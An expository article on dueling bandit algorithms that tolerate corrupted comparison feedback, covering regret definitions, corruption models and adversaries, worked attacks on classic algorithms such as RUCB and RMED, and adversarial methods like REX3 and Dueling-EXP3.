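# Dueling bandit algorithms that tolerate corrupted comparison feedback

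## Duels, regret and corrupted results

In a bandit problem, an algorithm called the learner picks one of several options in each round and sees a noisy reward for that pick. The options are called arms, after the levers of slot machines. The learner has to find the arm with the highest average reward while losing as little as possible on the others. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner instead picks two arms in each round and sees only which one won.

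Yue, Joachims and colleagues posed the dueling bandit problem in 2009 for settings in which people compare things more readily than they score them. Someone who has watched two films can usually name the better one but would struggle to give either a score. Search engines and recommender systems collect such comparisons, and language model developers now train on them too. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys algorithms for the problem, nearly all of them designed for feedback that is noisy but not corrupted.

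Dishonest feedback is common, with click fraud and fake reviews as examples. *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) shows that earlier dueling algorithms can fail badly after a small amount of tampering. Researchers therefore study how much loss a given amount of corruption must cause, and which algorithms come close to that minimum. They state the answers as formulas, but the same symbol often means different things in different papers, so the definitions need care.

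### One round, one bit

There are K arms and T rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner picks two arms. It may pick the same arm twice.
2. Chance decides the winner: arm i beats arm j with probability P(i, j).
3. The learner receives one bit, the identity of the winner.

The probabilities P(i, j) make up the preference matrix. P(i, j) and P(j, i) add up to 1, and an arm against itself wins half the time. The learner never sees the matrix and has to estimate it from wins and losses. Here is one with three arms, where each row gives the chance that the row's arm wins:

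| | against arm 1 | against arm 2 | against arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arm 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| arm 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| arm 3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Arm 1 is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other arm with probability above 1/2. The gap Δ of another arm is the Condorcet winner's probability of beating it minus 1/2. Here Δ₂ = 0.05 and Δ₃ = 0.20, so the smallest gap, Δmin, is 0.05. Smaller gaps take more duels to detect, on the order of 1/Δ². Distinguishing a 55% chance of winning from a fair coin takes on the order of 400 duels, while a 70% chance takes about 25.

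An arm's Borda score is its average probability of beating each of the other arms. Arm 1 scores (0.55 + 0.70)/2 = 0.625, arm 2 scores (0.45 + 0.95)/2 = 0.70, and arm 3 scores 0.175. Arm 2 has the highest score and is therefore the Borda winner, even though arm 1 beats each of the other arms more than half the time.

Researchers disagree about whether the Condorcet winner, arm 1, or the Borda winner, arm 2, should count as the best arm. The argument for arm 1 is that people prefer it when they see the two side by side. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) argues for the Borda winner with a more extreme example: one T-shirt design beats each rival 51% of the time, while another loses narrowly to that design but beats all the rest every time. Most shops would print the second. The paper also points out that a Condorcet winner may not exist, as when arm 1 beats arm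 2, arm 2 beats arm 3 and arm 3 beats arm 1, and it reports a real web-search dataset without one. A Borda winner always exists. It is also easy to estimate in principle, because an arm that duels a random opponent wins with probability equal to its Borda score. However, *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) explains that the learner may have to keep playing arms that the evidence already suggests are poor. For example, arm 2 is the Borda winner because of its record against arm 3, which can only be measured by playing arm 3.

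The choice between the Borda and Condorcet winners also determines which corrupted results do harm. Suppose an adversary tampers with duels between arms 2 and 3 until arm 2 appears to beat arm 3 with probability 0.75. Arm 2's Borda score then appears to fall to 0.60, making arm 1 look like the Borda winner even though the adversary did not tamper with any duel involving arm 1. Arm 1 is the Condorcet winner both before and after the tampering.

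### Regret

Regret is the total shortfall, over T rounds, of the arms played relative to the best arm. In a common version, a round with arms a and b adds (Δₐ + Δ_b)/2, where Δₐ is arm a's gap to the Condorcet winner. Playing arm 2 against arm 3 adds (0.05 + 0.20)/2 = 0.125. Playing arm 1, the Condorcet winner, against itself adds no regret but gives no information, so the learner must incur some regret to learn anything.

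Regret against the Borda winner uses differences in Borda score instead of the gaps, and an algorithm with no regret by one measure can have a lot by the other. Over a million rounds, a learner that always plays arm 1 against itself has zero Condorcet regret but 75,000 Borda regret, while one that always plays arm 2 against itself has zero Borda regret but 50,000 Condorcet regret.

Theorists judge algorithms mostly by how regret grows with T. If regret is proportional to T, the learner keeps losing at a steady rate. If regret is of order √T, the average loss per round shrinks as T grows, to about a thousandth at T = 1,000,000. Making that run a hundred times longer multiplies linear regret by 100, while √T rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and the natural logarithm of T rises only from 13.8 to 18.4.

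Logarithmic bounds usually divide by the gaps, though. A bound of the form log T/Δ, summed over the losing arms of the matrix above, gives 13.8/0.05 + 13.8/0.20, or about 345. With a gap of 0.001 a single term is already 13,800, and a √T bound that ignores the gaps is the better promise. (Real bounds also carry constants and factors of K, which these figures leave out.)

Regret varies from run to run, so a bound can apply to the average regret or to the regret in nearly every run. An algorithm that has a regret of 100 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 100,000 in the remaining one has an average regret of only about 200. A high-probability bound that holds in, say, 99.99% of runs would have to be at least 100,000, because the bad outcome occurs in 0.1% of runs.

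Pseudo-regret is a weaker measure than expected regret against the best arm in hindsight. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) defines it as the largest expected regret against any fixed arm. Because the expectation is taken before the maximum, the learner is not compared with an arm that turned out best by luck. Suppose a fair coin decides, each round, whether arm 1 is certain to beat arm 2 or certain to lose to it. Neither arm is better on average, so a learner that always plays arm 1 has zero pseudo-regret. After T rounds, however, one arm will have been stronger in more rounds, typically by a margin of order √T, and half the time that arm is arm 2.

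### Rewards, contexts and the link function

Three arms have three unknown win probabilities, one for each pair, but a thousand arms have 499,500, which is too many to estimate one at a time. Work on large sets of arms therefore assumes that each arm has a hidden reward and that the probability of winning a duel depends only on the difference between the two arms' rewards.

The version of the problem that matters most for corruption comes from *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024). In each round, the learner sees a context x, such as a user's request. Each arm a has d known numerical features φ(x, a) in that context, and its reward r(x, a) is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights θ that never change. Arm a beats arm b with probability σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where the link function σ is increasing and σ(0) = 1/2. The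 usual example is the logistic curve σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The learner has d weights to estimate, however many arms there are, and the best arm can change with the context.

If the probability that one arm beats another increases with the difference between their rewards, the arm with the highest reward is both the Condorcet and the Borda winner. The three-arm matrix above cannot come from such a model. With a logistic link, arm 1's row implies that its reward exceeds arm 2's by 0.20 and arm 3's by 0.85. Arm 2 should then beat arm 3 about 66% of the time, but the matrix gives 95%.

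The other quantity to know is κ, the smallest slope of the link function over the allowed reward differences. Where the function is nearly flat, each duel reveals little about the size of the reward difference, so it takes very many duels to distinguish an arm that wins 99.99% of the time from one that wins 99.995%. For the logistic link, κ is about 0.105 if reward differences can reach 2, and about 0.000045 if they can reach 10. In the second case, a bound with κ in the denominator is about 22,000 times larger than the same bound without it.

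### Converting one regret into another

Papers on corrupted duels define regret with different constant factors, and some measure a different quantity. The table gives the regret from a single duel between arms 2 and 3. Where a definition needs rewards, they come from a logistic link fitted to arm 1's row. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) uses half the reward-based regret of Di and colleagues. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines regret using σ, but it equals the sum of the two gaps.

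| Used by | Cost of a round with arms a and b | Arm 2 against arm 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues | Δₐ + Δ_b | 0.25 |
| Saha and Gaillard | (Δₐ + Δ_b)/2 | 0.125 |
| Di and colleagues | 2r* − r(a) − r(b), with r* the best reward | 1.05 |
| Oh | half of the line above | 0.52 |

The first two lines differ by a factor of 2. The conversion from gaps to rewards depends on the link σ. Each gap equals the reward difference times the slope of σ at some point between zero and that difference. For the logistic link, this slope lies between κ and 1/4, so regret in rewards is at least 4 times, and at most 1/κ times, the summed gaps. For a linear link with slope 1/2, the factor is exactly 2, which matches the conversion between utility-based and Condorcet regret in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018).

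Agarwal and colleagues call their sum "strong regret", but the survey by Busa-Fekete and colleagues uses that term for the larger of the two gaps (0.20 in the example) and calls the smaller one (0.05) weak regret. Weak regret is much easier to minimize, since a learner can drive it to zero by always including the best arm and experimenting freely with the other slot.

### Honest, adversarial and corrupted feedback

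With stochastic feedback, the preference matrix stays the same for the whole run. Each duel's outcome is an independent draw from it, so the results are noisy but not corrupted.

At the other extreme, Saha and colleagues allow an arbitrary preference matrix in every round, with all the matrices fixed before play begins. A Condorcet winner is a poor benchmark in this setting, because requiring one would force the adversary to favour the same arm in every round. They instead measure regret against the arm with the highest total Borda score over the run. They also study an intermediate case, in which the matrices may change but one arm's running average Borda score always exceeds every other arm's by a fixed margin.

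Corrupted feedback falls between honest and fully adversarial feedback. The true preference matrix stays fixed, but an adversary falsifies some of the results drawn from it. The corruption level C is the total amount of falsified feedback over the run. When C = 0, all feedback is honest. As C approaches T, the results may carry no information about the true matrix. An algorithm can aim for logarithmic regret plus a term that depends on C, whereas regret that small is impossible under fully adversarial feedback.

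For some purposes, corruption can be treated as a mild case of adversarial feedback. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, Di and Gu (2026) give two reasons why this reduction can fail in ordinary bandits with linear rewards. First, an adversary may choose its corruption after seeing the learner's pick, which no reward function fixed beforehand can imitate. Second, the learner is still evaluated on the true rewards, whatever feedback it saw.

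Regret can also be computed from either the true matrix or the falsified results. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) cites a result for ordinary bandits that these two regrets differ by at most order C. Saha and Gaillard use the same step for duels, where true regret is at most the regret on falsified results plus C. If a theorem bounds regret on the falsified results by 500 and C is 2,000, true regret is at most 2,500.

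### Who sees what, and when

A weak adversary must decide which results to falsify before it sees the learner's current choice. In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, a result is first drawn at random for every pair of arms. The adversary sees these results and the whole history, and can reverse any of the results. The learner then picks a duel and sees its result, which may have been reversed.

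A strong adversary acts after seeing the duel and its true winner. In the model of Di and colleagues, the learner picks two arms, the true winner is drawn at random, and the adversary then decides whether to flip the label. They argue that this order is more realistic because someone who labels a comparison dishonestly has seen the comparison.

An adversary that moves after the learner can limit its corruption to the duels the learner actually plays. Suppose the learner plays arm 1 against arm 2 in one round out of a hundred, and the adversary wants to corrupt fifty results of that duel. A strong adversary waits for fifty of those rounds and flips the result in each. A weak adversary doesn't know whether the learner will play the pair, so it has to reverse the pair's result in about 5,000 rounds for the learner to see fifty false results.

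Many algorithms amplify corruption by dividing each observation by the probability of having made it, so that rarely played arms get a fair estimate. Di and Gu show that a false result on an action with probability 0.01 then shifts the estimate by 100 units instead of 1. Against a weak adversary, the large weight cancels out on average because it rarely applies.

The weak adversary is at a disadvantage only if the learner is unpredictable. If the algorithm is deterministic, an adversary that knows the algorithm and the history can compute the next duel, so having to move first does not limit it. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for linear rewards. Agarwal and colleagues have their learner draw one of its two arms at random so that the adversary cannot compute the duel in advance.

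Liu and colleagues also show that the adversary's timing can be expressed through the way C is counted. A strong adversary, which acts after seeing the learner's action, can plan its response to every possible action in advance and then carry out only the one that applies. Both kinds of adversary can therefore be treated as moving first. For a strong adversary, C counts only the falsification of the action played in each round, while for a weak one it counts the largest falsification planned for any action. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) note in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* that the first total never exceeds the second. The regret per unit of corruption differs accordingly. With d features, Liu and colleagues find that the best achievable regret grows by order d for each unit of strong corruption and by order √d for each unit of weak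 corruption. At d = 100, these factors are 100 and 10.

### Four ways to count corruption

Duels allow more ways to count than ordinary rewards do, because each round has a whole table of results of which the learner sees one. Consider a run of four rounds on the three-arm matrix, with a weak adversary:

| Round | Results the adversary reverses | Duel the learner plays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 | 1–2 |
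| 2 | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| 3 | 1–3 and 2–3 | 1–3 |
| 4 | 1–2 and 1–3 | 2–3 |

The learner receives a false result in rounds 1 and 3. Suppose that arm 1 was the true winner both times. The four counts in use, with each pair counted once, come out as follows:

| What adds to C | Used by | Most that one round can add | Total for this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every altered entry of the comparison matrix | Agarwal and colleagues, in their general definition | K(K − 1)/2 | 8 |
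| Altered entries that involve the Condorcet winner | Agarwal and colleagues, in their regret bound; Saha and Gaillard | K − 1 | 5 |
| Flips of the duel actually played | Di and colleagues; Oh | 1 | 2 |
| Size of the shift in the utility difference | Cheng and colleagues | the size of the shift | about 10.2 |

In the last line, "utility" means hidden reward. The adversary of Cheng and colleagues adds a number to the difference in utility before the link function is applied, so it can change the odds of a result but cannot reverse the result itself. To produce the false results of rounds 1 and 3 with 99% reliability under a logistic link, it needs shifts of about 4.8 and 5.4. Two shifts of size 1 would give a total of 2, the same as the two flips in the line above, but would only lower arm 1's chance of winning from 0.55 to 0.31 in the first duel and from 0.70 to 0.46 in the second. One unit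 of C therefore guarantees a false result when the adversary can flip results, but only makes one more likely under Cheng and colleagues' definition.

If a theorem limits the damage from corruption to 10C, the limit for this run is 80, 50, 20 or 102, depending on which definition of C is used. The definitions differ more as the number of arms grows. With K = 100, a single round can add 4,950 to the first count, 99 to the second and 1 to the third, so the first two can far exceed T. The same problem arises in ordinary bandits, where Liu and colleagues list five measures of corruption for linear rewards alone. A single corruption of size 1 in a million rounds counts as 1 under the smallest measure, 1,000 under one that squares the errors, and 1,000,000 under the one that multiplies the largest error by T.

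The number of flips in played duels never exceeds the total number of altered entries, and neither does the number of altered entries that involve the Condorcet winner. A bound stated in either of these smaller counts therefore implies the same bound in the total count, provided that it holds against the same adversary, but the reverse does not follow. Either of the smaller counts can exceed the other. A flip in a played duel between arms 2 and 3 adds 1 to the played-duel count and nothing to the Condorcet count, while round 4 above adds 2 to the Condorcet count and nothing to the played-duel count.

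The learner usually cannot compute any of these totals. Agarwal and colleagues treat C as random because the adversary reacts to the learner's random choices. They seek an agnostic algorithm, meaning one that is not given C. Other algorithms take C, or an upper bound on it, as an input.

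## Algorithms for honest comparisons and how few false results defeat them (2009–2015)

Between 2009 and 2015, researchers reduced the regret of dueling bandit algorithms on honest feedback to order log T, and then brought the constant factor close to the smallest possible. These algorithms keep regret low by testing a losing arm only as often as needed to show that it loses. This also makes them easy to attack, because an adversary has to falsify only the few duels that decide which arm loses.

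### Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean

In 2009, Yue, Broder and colleagues proposed Interleaved Filter in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. The algorithm takes one arm as its candidate and plays it against each remaining arm in turn. For each opponent, it tracks the candidate's share of wins over n duels, with a margin of error of √(log(1/δ)/n), where δ = 1/(TK²).

1. If the candidate's share exceeds 1/2 by more than the margin, the algorithm drops the opponent for good.
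2. If the share falls below 1/2 by more than the margin, the algorithm drops the candidate for good and the opponent takes its place. A second version of the algorithm also drops every arm that was trailing the old candidate, however narrowly.
3. When only one arm remains, the algorithm plays it against itself until round T.

If two arms are Δ apart, the margin shrinks to Δ after log(TK²)/Δ² duels, or about 1,520 duels with two arms, Δ = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000. The margin is wide because dropping the best arm can cause regret of order T. Interleaved Filter makes that mistake with probability at most 1/T, so mistakes add only a constant to its expected regret. Its total expected regret is of order K log T/Δmin. This calculation relies on every result being honest.

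It also relies on a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If arm 1 is better than arm 2 and arm 2 is better than arm 3, arm 1 must beat arm 3 by at least as much as it beats arm 2, and by at least as much as arm 2 beats arm 3. The three-arm matrix in the previous section violates this condition because arm 1 beats arm 3 by only 0.20, while arm 2 beats arm 3 by 0.45.

*Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) relaxed the condition by letting the best arm's margin fall short by up to a factor of γ. In a test of six search functions on the arXiv preprint server, γ = 1.5 was enough, but the three-arm matrix needs γ = 2.25. The regret bound of the paper's algorithm, Beat the Mean, includes a factor of γ⁷, which is about 290 for that matrix.

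Beat the Mean picks the arm with the fewest recorded duels and plays it against a random remaining arm, which may be itself, so each arm's share of wins estimates how it does against the average remaining arm. Once the best and worst shares differ by at least two margins of error, the algorithm permanently drops the worst arm and deletes its duels from the record. Like Interleaved Filter, it plays the last remaining arm until round T. In simulations with up to 500 arms, its regret varied much less from run to run than that of Interleaved Filter, which depends heavily on the first candidate.

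### RUCB and RMED

Relative Upper Confidence Bound, or RUCB, doesn't need to know T in advance and assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. In *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) tested how often that assumption holds, using 64 features for ranking search results. At every subset size, more than 97% of the subsets of these features had a Condorcet winner, while a consistent ordering of all the arms became rare as the subsets grew.

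In round t, RUCB makes an optimistic estimate of arm i's chance of beating each arm j. The estimate is arm i's share of wins against arm j plus a bonus of √(α ln t/n), where n is the number of duels between them and α is a constant above 1/2. RUCB picks a champion from the arms whose estimates are all at least 1/2. The opponent is the arm with the highest estimate against the champion. The champion's estimate against itself is set to 1/2, so RUCB plays the champion against itself when every rival's estimate is lower.

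RUCB never permanently drops an arm. Its bonus grows with ln t, so an arm that has not played for a long time eventually gets another duel, though these retests become rarer. With high probability, after an initial period, an arm with gap Δ meets the Condorcet winner at most 4α ln t/Δ² times. The bound in the 2013 version still grew with the number of pairs of arms. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014) chose the champion partly at random and proved regret of order K log T.

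Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, proposed Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence, or RMED. It scores each arm by how poorly its record fits the hypothesis that it is the Condorcet winner. If arm i has won a share p of its n duels against a rival, and p is at most 1/2, that rival adds n·d(p, 1/2) to the score. Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

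d(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The KL divergence between p and q measures how quickly an observed win rate of p becomes implausible if the true win probability is q. RMED treats e⁻ᴵ as the likelihood that an arm with score I is the Condorcet winner. It keeps testing an arm while the arm's score is within about log t of the lowest score. The opponent is usually the arm with the lowest score.

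In simulations, the simplest version of RMED had less than half the regret of RUCB on every dataset except an artificial one with cyclic preferences. One of the datasets contained Japanese diners' preferences among 16 kinds of sushi.

### The least regret possible on honest feedback

Komiyama and colleagues also proved that an algorithm that keeps regret low on every preference matrix with a Condorcet winner must play arm i against arm j about log T/d(P(i, j), 1/2) times to establish that i loses to j. If it stops after n duels, with n well below that number, the same results would appear with probability of about e^(−n·d) under a slightly different matrix in which i is the Condorcet winner. Because this probability is much more than 1/T, the algorithm would spend nearly all its T rounds on the wrong arm often enough for its average regret under that matrix to grow as a power of T.

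The Condorcet winner isn't always the opponent that rules out an arm with the least regret. Suppose the regret of a duel is half the sum of the two arms' gaps. In the three-arm matrix with T = 1,000,000, ruling out arm 2 takes about 2,760 duels with arm 1, for a regret of 69. Ruling out arm 3 takes 168 duels with arm 1, for a regret of 17, but only 28 duels with arm 2, for a regret of 3.5. The minimum total regret is therefore about 72.

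When an arm's gap Δ is small, d is close to 2Δ², so ruling the arm out against the Condorcet winner adds about log T/(4Δ) to the regret. Summing over the losing arms gives a lower bound of order Σ log T/Δ, which Saha and Gaillard call well known. Regret can be lower if a losing arm is easier to rule out against another arm, as with arm 3, which arm 2 beats easily. Yue and colleagues proved the bound when all the gaps are equal.

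A version of RMED matches the exact minimum as T goes to infinity, but at any finite T the guarantees of these algorithms include further terms. Saha and Gaillard point out that the earlier bounds carry an extra 1/Δmin² or a factor of K². If an algorithm's regret can reach 1/Δ² before the logarithmic term matters, its regret is largest when the gap is about T^(−1/3). At T = 1,000,000, that regret could be of order 10,000 instead of the 1,000 that √T would give.

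### Making the worse arm look better

Agarwal and colleagues attack all four algorithms with a single construction. There are two arms, and arm 1 beats arm 2 with probability 1/2 + Δ. The adversary leaves every win of arm 2 alone. When arm 1 wins, the adversary reverses the result with probability 4Δ/(1 + 2Δ). The learner then sees arm 1 win with probability

(1/2 + Δ) × (1 − 2Δ)/(1 + 2Δ) = 1/2 − Δ.

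The adversary reverses the result in a fraction 2Δ of the attacked rounds. The results then have the same distribution as honest duels in which arm 2 is better by Δ, so no statistical test can tell the two situations apart while the attack lasts.

With Δ = 0.1, the adversary reverses each of arm 1's wins with probability 0.4/1.2 = 1/3. Arm 1 wins 60% of honest duels, so the adversary produces an average of 0.2 false results per attacked duel, and arm 1 appears to win 40% of the time. Each algorithm needs on the order of log T/Δ² duels to settle on arm 2. At T = 1,000,000 this is about 1,400 duels, ignoring constants, and about 280 of them have false results. The total corruption is of order log T/Δ.

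The attack differs slightly from one algorithm to another:

- Against Interleaved Filter, the adversary attacks from the first round until the algorithm drops arm 1. It can then stop, because arm 1 never plays again.
- The same approach works against Beat the Mean. Its opponents are random, so the adversary can't tell which rounds will pit the two arms against each other and has to attack them all until the algorithm drops arm 1.
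- RUCB keeps retesting arm 1, so the adversary must falsify some of the retests too. It attacks only the rounds in which the two arms will meet, which it can compute from past results. The random choice of champion doesn't prevent this with two arms. Whenever both could be champion, the duel is arm 1 against arm 2 whichever one RUCB picks.
- RMED's choice of duel is fully determined by past results, and the adversary again attacks only when the two arms will meet.

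The table lists the constants calculated from each algorithm's rule for Δ = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000, ignoring random fluctuations. For RUCB, it uses α = 0.51, as in Zoghi and colleagues' experiments; for Beat the Mean, the narrower of its two margins; and for RMED, the simplest version, without the optional extra exploration. The last column is for a cruder adversary that reverses every win of arm 1.

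| Algorithm | Attacked rounds | False results | False results if every win of arm 1 is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filter | 1,520 | 304 | 37 |
| Beat the Mean | 12,160 | 2,430 | 290 |
| RUCB | 705 | 141 | 17 |
| RMED | 686 | 137 | 12 |

The two algorithms that waste the fewest duels when feedback is honest also take the fewest false results to defeat. Reversing every win by the best arm takes fewer false results than Agarwal and colleagues' subtler attack, because an arm that always loses is soon ruled out. Twelve false results in a million rounds are enough to defeat RMED. The subtler attack makes the corrupted run a mirror image of an honest one, which is useful for proving limits that apply to every algorithm.

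In each case the algorithm spends nearly all of its million rounds playing arm 2 against itself. Each such round adds 0.1 to regret, so the total is close to ΔT = 100,000, or twice that under Agarwal and colleagues' definition of regret. The minimum regret on honest feedback is about 34. These are worst cases, and the adversary needs to know which arm is better and, for the subtler attack, by how much. But it needs to falsify few results. The 137 false results against RMED are about 0.014% of the rounds.

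### Why regret must grow with C

A better algorithm could resist a few hundred false results, but no algorithm can avoid regret that grows in proportion to the corruption level C. Agarwal and colleagues prove this with the same two arms. The adversary now attacks only during the first C/(2Δ) rounds, which takes about C false results.

Compare this run with an honest one in which arm 2 really is better by Δ. During those first rounds the learner sees the same distribution of results in both, so it must behave the same way in both:

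| Duel the learner plays | Regret if arm 1 is better (corrupted run) | Regret if arm 2 is better (honest run) |
|---|---|---|
| arm 1 against arm 1 | 0 | Δ |
| arm 1 against arm 2 | Δ/2 | Δ/2 |
| arm 2 against arm 2 | Δ | 0 |

Whatever the learner plays, the regrets in the two runs add up to Δ per round. Over C/(2Δ) rounds they add up to C/2, so at least one run has regret of C/4 or more. With C = 1,000 and Δ = 0.1, the attack lasts 5,000 rounds and the regret is at least 250 in at least one run.

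The large regret may occur only in the honest run, as it would for an algorithm that always favoured arm 1. An algorithm with regret of order log T/Δ on honest feedback can't have large regret there, so once C is much larger than log T/Δ, its regret in the corrupted run must be of order C. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) proves a similar result for ordinary reward bandits: if an algorithm is optimal on honest feedback, its regret must grow linearly with C, even if it is given C.

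The proof needs only a weak adversary, which applies the same random rule to each new result and doesn't react to the learner's choices or past results. Stronger adversaries can do the same, so the limit applies to them as well. No algorithm can therefore guarantee regret of lower order than log T/Δ plus a term proportional to C. Because the proof uses only two arms, it doesn't show how much larger the corruption term must be with many arms or small gaps.

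### Keeping every arm in play and choosing at random

The attacks suggest two rules for robust algorithms, which Agarwal and colleagues take from earlier work on ordinary bandits.

The first is never to discard an arm for good. Interleaved Filter drops arm 1 after about 1,520 attacked duels and never plays it again in the 998,480 honest rounds that follow. If it instead kept playing arm 1 against arm 2 in one round out of a hundred, another 1,520 honest duels would bring arm 1's share of wins back up to 1/2. That would take 152,000 rounds, and the regret would be about 15,000 instead of 100,000. The extra tests also add regret when the feedback is honest. Testing in one round out of a hundred for the whole run leads to a regret of 500, far above the minimum of 34, so a good algorithm has to adjust how often it tests each arm to the size of that arm's gap.

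The second rule is to choose duels at random. RUCB and RMED already retest losing arms, but at predictable times. If a weak adversary couldn't predict RUCB's retests, it would have to falsify results at the same rate throughout the run, about 200,000 in total instead of 141. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm, Winner Isolation With Recourse, follows both rules.

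## Comparisons chosen entirely by an adversary (2014–2021)

At the opposite extreme from honest feedback, an adversary chooses a new preference matrix every round, with no fixed underlying matrix. An algorithm that does well on every such sequence can also cope with false results, because the adversary could have chosen matrices that produce them. Researchers worked out two versions of this problem between 2014 and 2021. Over T rounds, regret grows like √T in one and T^(2/3) in the other.

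### Regret when no arm stays best

If the best arm changes from round to round, the usual benchmark for regret is the single arm with the highest total value over the whole run. Suppose that, over a million rounds, arm 1 is worth 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, arm 2 is the reverse, and arm 3 is worth 0.6 throughout. Arms 1 and 2 total 500,000 each and arm 3 totals 600,000, so arm 3 is the benchmark even though it is not the best arm in any round.

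A learner that always plays arm 3 has zero regret, while one that switches from arm 1 to arm 2 at the right moment collects 400,000 more. Low regret is therefore a weaker guarantee here than with honest feedback. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, call competing with a fixed arm a "modest goal". They also note that regret against the best arm of each round can be of order T. For example, if a fair coin decides each round which of two arms is better, no learner can avoid regret of that order.

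In the work below, the adversary may know the algorithm but fixes its sequence in advance, so it cannot react to the learner's random choices.

### REX3

Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, sketched the adversarial problem in a short note. They stated that regret is at least of order √(KT), as in ordinary bandits, and that two ordinary bandit algorithms, each choosing one of the two arms, could come close to this lower bound. Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot (2015), in *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits*, replaced the pair with a single algorithm, REX3, and proved a regret bound for it.

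In their model, the adversary gives each arm a utility between 0 and 1 in every round. The learner's reward is the average utility of the two arms it plays, but it sees only the result of the duel. REX3 adapts EXP3, a standard algorithm for ordinary bandits with adversarial rewards. It keeps a weight for each arm, initially 1, and repeats these steps:

1. Set each arm's probability pᵢ to (1 − γ) times its share of the total weight, plus γ/K. The second term keeps every arm in play.
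2. Draw arms a and b independently from these probabilities.
3. If a beats b, multiply a's weight by exp(γ/(2K·pₐ)) and b's weight by exp(−γ/(2K·p_b)). If the arms tie or are the same, change nothing.

One duel thus provides an estimate for both arms, +1/(2pₐ) for the winner and −1/(2p_b) for the loser. An arm's utility cannot be determined from a comparison, but Gajane and colleagues prove that, on average, each arm's estimate equals its utility minus the average utility of the arms REX3 is currently drawing. Subtracting the same amount from every arm leaves their order unchanged, so the estimates still favour the best arm.

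For example, suppose three arms have utilities 1, 0 and 1, and REX3 draws them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average utility of a draw is then 0.7. Arm 2 meets arm 1 in 30% of rounds and arm 3 in 12%. It loses every time, and each loss gives an estimate of −1/0.6. Over all rounds, its estimate averages −0.42/0.6 = −0.7, which is its utility of 0 minus 0.7. The estimates for arms 1 and 3 both average +0.3.

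With the best choice of γ, REX3's expected regret is of order √(K ln K · T). The lower bound of order √(KT) comes from turning a dueling algorithm into an ordinary bandit algorithm, which plays the dueling algorithm's two chosen arms in consecutive rounds and gives it the difference between their rewards as feedback. If rewards have a fixed distribution, dueling regret below this order would give the ordinary algorithm lower regret than is possible.

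The proof of the upper bound assumes that the feedback equals the difference between the two arms' utilities, rather than only identifying the winner. When every utility is 0 or 1, the feedback is a win, a tie or a loss. With three or more arms, at least two have the same utility, so some pair is always tied. Saha and colleagues object that this feedback is closer to that of an ordinary bandit. Breaking ties with a fair coin would keep the estimates correct on average, but the proof does not cover that case.

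*Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent method that needs only the winner of each comparison. It covers options that vary continuously, such as a numerical setting, with a loss function that changes every round. The method's regret over T rounds is of order T^(3/4) for general convex losses, and close to √T if the losses are also smooth and strongly convex.

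### Arbitrary matrices and the Borda benchmark

Giving every arm a utility in each round ranks all the arms, which rules out cyclic preferences. Saha and colleagues don't assume utilities and measure regret against their Borda benchmark. A round's regret is the benchmark arm's Borda score minus the average Borda score of the two arms played.

Their algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, works as follows:

1. Draw arms x and y independently from the current probabilities q.
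2. If x wins, give x an estimated score of 1/(K·q(x)·q(y)). Every other arm gets 0, and so does x if it loses.
3. Add the estimates to each arm's running total, and make each arm's weight proportional to exp(η × total), where η sets the speed of learning.
4. Mix the weights with a uniform distribution, which gets a share γ, to obtain the next probabilities.

Dueling-EXP3's estimate is correct on average for a modified Borda score that includes a duel of the arm against itself, a change that leaves the ranking of the arms the same. The estimate divides by two probabilities, while REX3's divides by one. In the utility model, a duel with any opponent gives information about an arm's advantage, so REX3 can compare the arm with whichever opponent it is already playing. A Borda score weights all opponents equally, so Dueling-EXP3 has to correct for drawing some of them less often than others.

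The second division makes the estimates noisy. Suppose the algorithm picks the arms in the first section's three-arm matrix with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Arm 2's estimate is then 1/(3 × 0.1 × 0.8), or about 4, when it beats arm 1, and about 33 when it beats arm 3. Its true average is 0.63.

The regret bound adds up three costs:

- Uniform draws cost up to γT.
- Learning slowly costs log K/η.
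- Noise costs ηKT/γ. The corresponding term for an ordinary bandit is ηKT, without the division by γ.

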